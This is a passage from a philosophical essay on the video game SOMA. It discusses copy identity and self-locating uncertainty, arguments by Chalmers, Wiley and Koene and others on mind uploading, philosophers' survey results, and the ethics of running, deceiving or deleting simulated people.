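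This is the closest the subject comes to a coin toss, but the 1/2 measures a man's ignorance of where he is now. It does not mean that Al had an even chance of becoming the copy the night before. He knew then that he was Al and what the researchers were going to do.

SOMA leaves little room even for this uncertainty. Abion47 allowed that two identical rooms would make a toss *feel* real, but noted that in the game the source and copy wake in different places and can see which is which. If Bass had kept her eyes shut when the machine stopped, and her copy had woken at the same moment with hers shut too, each could have thought she had an even chance of being on the ARK until she looked. Simon-2 has no such uncertainty, because he wakes on the station without knowing that anyone has copied him.

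Elga's distinction also helps with a claim Salisbury makes about the ending. She badly wanted to be the one who got to the ARK, and thinks this made sense for her as a player, because she could have followed either Simon. But she denies that it would be rational for Simon-3 to wish he had been the one uploaded, because the reverse outcome would have left him in the same position. There would still be one Simon on the sea floor and one on the ARK, with the same memories and thoughts.

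She is right that the swap would change nothing. If Simon-3 wishes the two had traded identities with everything else the same, it is hard to say what he is wishing for. But he may only be wishing that he were not where he is. After the scan, his "I" refers to one man, who is trapped in the dark and would rather be somewhere sunny. Suppose he and Simon-4 had first woken in identical closed rooms. Each could reasonably have hoped to find the ARK outside the door, and the one who found the sea floor would have had good reason to be disappointed. Seeing the control panel straight away does not make Simon-3's disappointment irrational. But he cannot reasonably blame bad luck, as though the scan might have sent him the other way.

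### A record of wins

Simon-3 had one more reason to expect the ARK, which was that it had always worked before. The four Simons remember the three scans like this:

| | Toronto | Omicron | Launch site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon-1 | stayed | | |
| Simon-2 | seemed to move | stayed | |
| Simon-3 | seemed to move | seemed to move | stayed |
| Simon-4 | seemed to move | seemed to move | seemed to move |

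(Simon-2 learns that he stayed only if the player lets him wake up.)

Just before the launch, Simon-3 remembers two scans and two wins. With an ordinary coin, two heads in a row would be slight evidence that it favours heads, because it could have landed tails. But each Simon is copied from the one before, so the newest remembers only wins, however many scans there have been. He would have the same record whether the toss was fair, rigged or imaginary, so he can't use it to predict the next scan. In the 2015 thread, norwegianboyee came close to this point by noticing that Simon-3 would always feel like the winner.

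The crew's observations were misleading in the opposite direction, because anyone scanned twice would have got up from the chair both times. The human Catherine's "They all lose" was as one-sided as Simon-3's confidence, though she at least understood why.

In GhylTarvoke's thread, a player called Corbent compares the game to *The Prestige*, a film in which a magician uses a duplicating machine every night and one of the two men dies. The magician speaks of the courage it took to climb in without knowing which man he would be. Anyone alive to make that speech would remember coming through safely every time, however the machine worked.

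### Preparing for both

Simon can plan sensibly without settling any of this. Both successors will know whatever he learns before a scan, so if one will have to keep the pumps running on the sea floor and the other find his way around a simulated city, he can study both the pumps and the map. He only needs to care about both men, whether or not either will be him. Someone who believed in a fair toss would do much the same, since he might turn out to be either.

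People seem to find this natural. In *Putting your money where your self is*, Woike, Collard and Hood (2020) asked participants to divide compensation money between the two people who resulted when an accident split one person in two. According to De Freitas and Rips, most participants divided it equally.

Simon-3 made plans only for the ARK. Tampere University's essay raises the possibility that, after the credits, he might go back to find his earlier self and start some sort of community. He could do so only if he had left Simon-2 alive at Omicron. If he had expected all along that a man with his memories would be left at the launch site, he would have had a selfish reason to spare Simon-2 and a good reason not to quarrel with Catherine.

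## What writers have drawn from the game on uploading and digital suffering

Philosophers who write about uploading, which means running a mind on a computer from a scan of the brain, distinguish a scan that kills the original from one that leaves him alive, as in the game. If the pilot seat at the launch site had killed Simon-3 as it scanned him, he would not have been left behind on the sea floor. The game could have cut straight from the countdown to the trees on the ARK, and most players would probably have felt that he made it.

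Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes three procedures. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain, cut it into layers, record the neurons and their connections, and load the result into a computer model. In gradual uploading, tiny devices attach to neurons, learn what each one does and take its place, until no biological neurons remain. Non-destructive uploading, the kind used in all three of Simon's scans, would need a scanner fine enough to record a working brain without harming it, and Chalmers saw no prospect of one soon.

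### Whether the upload would be you

Chalmers first asks whether an upload would be conscious. He imagines devices replacing the neurons of a man called Dave one by one, each doing exactly what the old neuron did. Dave would behave as he would have anyway and keep saying that he is conscious. If his consciousness disappeared along the way, it either vanished all at once when a device replaced one tiny part, or faded while he insisted that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and concludes that the finished upload would be conscious too. He assumes that a computer can reproduce everything neurons do, and people who think consciousness is essentially biological reject his conclusion.

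Even if an upload is conscious, it might not be the person who was uploaded. An exact twin of Chalmers would have experiences just like his, but if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead. His argument against surviving a destructive upload begins with a case like SOMA's. A scanner creates a digital copy of Dave, called DigiDave, and leaves the biological one, BioDave, unharmed. BioDave keeps Dave's friends and possessions, and it is natural to think he has a right to them because he is Dave and DigiDave isn't. If DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave.

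The argument on the other side starts from gradual uploading, in which devices replace 1% of Dave's brain every month for a hundred months. No single replacement seems enough to kill him, so he appears to survive them all. The same should hold if the process takes hours, minutes or seconds. It would then be strange if he died when a machine replaced the whole brain at once.

These arguments cannot both be right about destructive uploading. Chalmers thinks the optimist should treat the non-destructive case as branching, so that Dave survives as both the original and the upload. He thinks the pessimist should say that gradual uploading preserves the person through a series of partly replaced brains, which instant replacement skips. He leans towards optimism and would happily upload gradually, but he would hesitate before a destructive scan.

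Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that no one is justified in preferring gradual replacement to destructive scanning. They assume that both methods produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom. They also describe an intermediate procedure in which devices learn the function of every neuron, then all take over at once when a switch is flipped.

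Replacing all the neurons at once differs from scanning and copying mainly in distance. But even gradual replacement moves each neuron's function by something like 10 to 100 microns, because an artificial neuron cannot sit exactly where the real one is. Over a whole brain, these moves add up to hundreds of kilometres or more. If they do no harm, a move of a few metres across an operating theatre should do none either. Replacing all the neurons at once differs from gradual replacement only in speed, and even gradual replacement would be fast, since finishing in a hundred days would mean replacing 10,000 neurons every second. Wiley and Koene see no reason why replacement should start to kill the patient at some particular rate. They conclude that either gradual replacement and scanning and copying both preserve the person or neither does, and they think both do.

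This is a good argument against anyone who thinks distance or speed matters in itself. It is weaker against Chalmers's pessimist, who can say that what matters is whether each new part joins a working brain that still contains old parts. That can happen quickly or slowly, but never in a destructive scan. It also doesn't help much that the finished brains are exactly alike, because the brains of Chalmers and his twin are too. Wiley and Koene compare a mind to a song, which stays the same on every recording. They apply this only to destructive procedures, and say that a mind splits into two equal descendants if the source survives. But a new recording has the same song on it whether or not an older one survives. Simon-3 could agree that the mind on the ARK is the same as his in this sense and be no better off.

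A forum writer called Usul, in *Your transhuman copy is of questionable value to your meat self*, sides with the person in the chair. Usul argues that if you have your brain scanned before rafting on lava and the raft sinks, the backup doesn't change what dying is like. Usul compares it to life insurance, which may comfort your family but does nothing for you. If the scan itself destroys your brain, Usul thinks you die, and whoever enjoys life in the computer afterwards only feels like you.

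One commenter replies with a thought experiment in which galactic overlords have been destroying and rebuilding every human each night. They offer to leave Usul alone for a month and then kill him without making another copy. Anyone who believes that being rebuilt is death should accept, because it means living for a month instead of a day. Usul jokes that he would probably give in at about four in the morning. He is also unsure about slow replacement of the brain, since the same process might build a second brain and leave the first intact. Wiley and Koene also make this point, which counts against treating gradual uploading as obviously safe.

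### What the ending leaves open

SOMA supports Usul in the case it depicts. Simon-3 experiences no benefit from Simon-4's existence, and a person who expects to survive a scan unharmed should not pay for one in the hope of seeing the ARK. The ending also makes it easy to accept that DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, but it doesn't prove this, because someone who believes in branching would expect the same two scenes.

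The step from there to the destructive case is harder, and the game cannot help with it. A closest-continuer theorist, for instance, will say that the copy is the same person only if the source is gone. Filming the destructive version and asking the man on the ARK whether he had survived would not help either. Sawa's article on identity in the game, *Fragmented Minds* (2025), quotes Olle Häggström's remark that people who had been through a teleporter would all feel like the same person "no matter what the true answer is".

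Audiences are easily swayed by whom a story leaves alive. SlashFilm's *Black Mirror's Happiest Episode Is A Reimagining Of This Sci-Fi Horror Story* treats "San Junipero", a 2016 television episode, as an optimistic version of SOMA. The episode ends with two women together in a simulated town after their bodies have died, so neither has a living original asking why she was left behind.

Philosophers are more doubtful about uploading than about teleportation. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which 1,785 philosophers completed. About 1,600 answered the question on a teletransporter that rebuilds the traveller from new matter, and about 1,000 the question on replacing a brain with a digital emulation. These are the shares who accepted or leaned towards each answer:

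| | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Mind uploading | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |

Some of the extra pessimism may come from doubts about whether a computer could be conscious. In the 2009 survey, 38% of respondents chose survival on the teletransporter question and 31% chose death. That survey covered fewer departments and counted answers differently, so the reversal does not show that philosophers changed their minds. In 2009, 67% of those who favoured a psychological view of identity chose survival, compared with 12% of those who favoured a biological view.

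*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) asked a similar question of people who work on preserving the dead for later revival: whether emulating a brain could count as reviving someone. One respondent wrote that "Identity is as identity does". A faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about the idea would be enthusiastic about being an emulation, and an emulation of a doubter would probably be upset. This fits Catherine and Simon rather well, but it only predicts what a copy will say.

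Gäb (2023), in *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, thinks that nobody can know the answer. He imagines a cable that makes your brain mirror his, so that you see the flower in front of him exactly as he does. The two of you would still have separate experiences. Having the same thoughts and memories is therefore not enough to make a future experience yours, and no theory explains what is. He still says that a dying person should probably upload, because there is nothing to lose. The public may be starting to agree. *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, a survey built around two fictional uploaded characters, found that a growing number of people would upload if their bodies were dying.

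But Gäb considers only the risk that the upload will not be you. Another risk is that it might be you and belong to somebody who doesn't care what happens to you. *Practitioner forecasts* notes that this may worry people more if they expect the upload to be them.

### The man with the security code

Jenelle Salisbury's post on the Blog of the APA describes a scene on the station in which Simon-2 and Catherine need a security code that only Catherine's dead colleagues knew. The player starts up the colleagues' stored scans and questions them. Anyone who wakes somewhere other than the scanner room panics. The man who knows the code reveals it only after several attempts, when Catherine manages to talk to him as though he has just had an ordinary scan.

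Each attempt starts from the same stored moment, so he never remembers the earlier ones. If he is conscious, forgetting them does not make them harmless, just as a patient who wakes during surgery still feels pain even if he forgets it afterwards. Switching him off may matter less than frightening him. On Parfit's view, ending a run after a few minutes is like taking the sleeping pill that erases half an hour of memory, since the stored scan still holds everything else, but that is little comfort if nobody intends to run the scan again.

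In the attempt that works, the simulated man suffers least and Catherine deceives him most. Even if the simulation felt nothing, one could object to this attempt because the living man had not agreed to let anyone search his memory for passwords.

Salisbury thinks the people in storage did not understand what a scan was. They expected to get up from the chair and leave a copy somewhere else, and had not considered that someone could wake them millions of times, or that each time would feel like the direct continuation of sitting down. Because you cannot know what others will do with the data, she advises against being scanned, unless perhaps you are the last human alive.

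### Robots that think they are human

Some of the machines on the station run scans of the crew and do not know they are machines. One believes he is Carl Semken, says he can see his own hands and feet, and tells Simon to get his eyes checked. Simon later finds Carl's body. Another has the mind of Robin Bass, who had been very nervous about the coin toss. She thinks she is on the ARK, is relieved that nothing went wrong, and wants to apologise to Catherine. She wonders where everybody is, and Simon cannot bring himself to tell her.

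Sawa describes both as trapped in their own perception of the world. She compares a scan to copying a file onto a pen drive, which leaves the old file on the computer, and thinks most of the characters don't understand this. She reads the game as an answer to transhumanists such as Nick Bostrom, who hope that technology will free people from the limits of their bodies. Simon has a new body and a sort of second life, but he is miserable. Sawa also argues that the player and Simon work out who he is together, so identity comes from the interaction between human and machine rather than from one mind alone.

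Her reading explains why the game is so effective, but Simon is weak evidence about uploading in general. He woke without warning in a wrecked station after everyone he knew had died, which would depress most people in any body. Catherine, who is also a copy and has no body, feels "about as human as before, but as if suspended in air", and gets on with her work.

In one scene, the player needs a part from a robot that is wandering about and talking happily to itself, and has to beat the robot until it stops. Explaining to Game Developer why this should trouble anyone, Thomas Grip said that hurting a person is wrong because it gives that person a very bad experience, while nobody wrongs a metal can by being cruel to it. He asked why he should care whether robots were hurt if he were sure they could not have experiences.

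Grip's question makes the robot's moral claim depend on whether it is conscious, and few people can be sure of that. When Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers which groups have some conscious members, 39.2% accepted or leaned towards including future AI systems and 26.8% rejected the idea. They did not ask about copies of human brains, for which Chalmers's argument from replacing neurons gives a stronger case. SOMA can't provide the missing evidence, because showing the world through Simon-2's eyes already assumes that there is something it is like to be him. Still, a serious possibility that the robot is conscious gives the player a strong moral reason not to take the spare part.

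### Ending Simon-2

At Omicron, Salisbury switched Simon-2 off while he was still unconscious. She thought he did not deserve to wake up stuck there and believe the scan had failed, and said it would have been different in a less dreadful place.

Noiseless Chatter's *How video games can solve the problem of trolley problems* describes its writer doing the same, to his surprise. He had always believed that a copy of a person is not that person, and had dismissed the idea of caring what happens to a simulation of himself. Yet he walked over to the chair thinking, "I can't leave myself here." He concluded that the game had shown him a flaw in his reasoning that he would not have found by answering a questionnaire.

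His reaction may have shown him less than he thought. He had been controlling Simon-2 for hours, and one can pity a man in a hopeless place without being that man. His reaction does count against the belief that a simulated person's suffering doesn't matter, which he had not distinguished from the belief that the simulated person would not be him.

Maya Posch (2015), in *The ethics of copying the soul*, calls killing Simon-2 murder, even if the player means it kindly, because it takes away his right to decide for himself. She regards copying as a form of reproduction and compares killing the person one was copied from to killing a parent. She also finds hypocrisy in the ending, where Simon-3 is furious at being left behind and takes no comfort in another Simon's escape.

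The comparison with a parent is strained, since the two men remember the same childhood. Her point about consent is much better. Simon-3 knows Simon-2's mind more closely than any relative knows a patient's, but he has the comfort of having got out, and he is only guessing what Simon-2 would want. At the launch site he begs Catherine not to leave him alone and does not ask to die, which suggests that the guess could be wrong. Waiting for Simon-2 to wake and asking him would frighten them both, but it would respect his choice. Leaving him alive without any explanation is hard to defend on either writer's view. All of this assumes that Simon-2 can suffer, and if he can't, the player is only deciding whether to turn off a machine.

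### Permission to reuse a scan

In Toronto, Munshi tells Simon that the scan will hurt about as much as having his picture taken, a line that Bullet Points Monthly (2024) quotes to show how harmless the scene looks on a first playthrough. The treatment fails. According to TheGamer, Simon asks near the end of his life for the scan to stay in storage so that it can help others. In Noiseless Chatter's account, Munshi asks for permission and Simon gives it without hesitation, having no reason to refuse. Programmers then use the scan as a common template for complex AIs, as Haywire Magazine's *Storyplay* recounts, before the WAU uses it.

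Simon-1 was generous, but he probably could not give permission for this. If the copy is somebody else, he was agreeing to things that would happen to another person, and if the copy is him, nobody had described to him the future he was agreeing to. Simon-2 could not agree either, because nobody can ask a scan anything until it is running. Parents also bring people into existence without their consent, but they are expected to look after them.

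"Lena", a 2021 short story by the writer qntm, is written as an encyclopaedia article about MMAcevedo, the first brain scan of its kind, which becomes a standard tool that people copy and put to work until it is obsolete. The title refers to a photograph of a *Playboy* model that engineers used for decades as a test image. *Vat Brains Dream of Deletion* (2023) quotes the passage about Acevedo, the man who was scanned. He guarded his scan carefully at first. By the end of his life, operators could run simulated people in banks of millions at a hundred times normal speed, and he called being uploaded the greatest mistake he had ever made. At that speed, a million copies would live through some 270,000 years of experience in a single day. If they are conscious, that could be more suffering than anything in SOMA.

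Mercator (2023), in *A Literary Analysis of “Lena” from an AI Perspective*, likens how people in the story use brain scans to how people use large language models and image generators. However, Chalmers's argument that an upload would be conscious does not apply to a language model, because a language model is not a neuron-by-neuron copy of anyone.

Acevedo wanted to delete every copy of himself, which would mean millions of deaths if the copies are people. He might have said, as Salisbury did about Simon-2, that it would be a mercy, but these copies were awake and working, so somebody could have asked them whether they wanted to be deleted. If the copies feel nothing, he had little to regret on their behalf, though he might still have objected to what others did with his memories.
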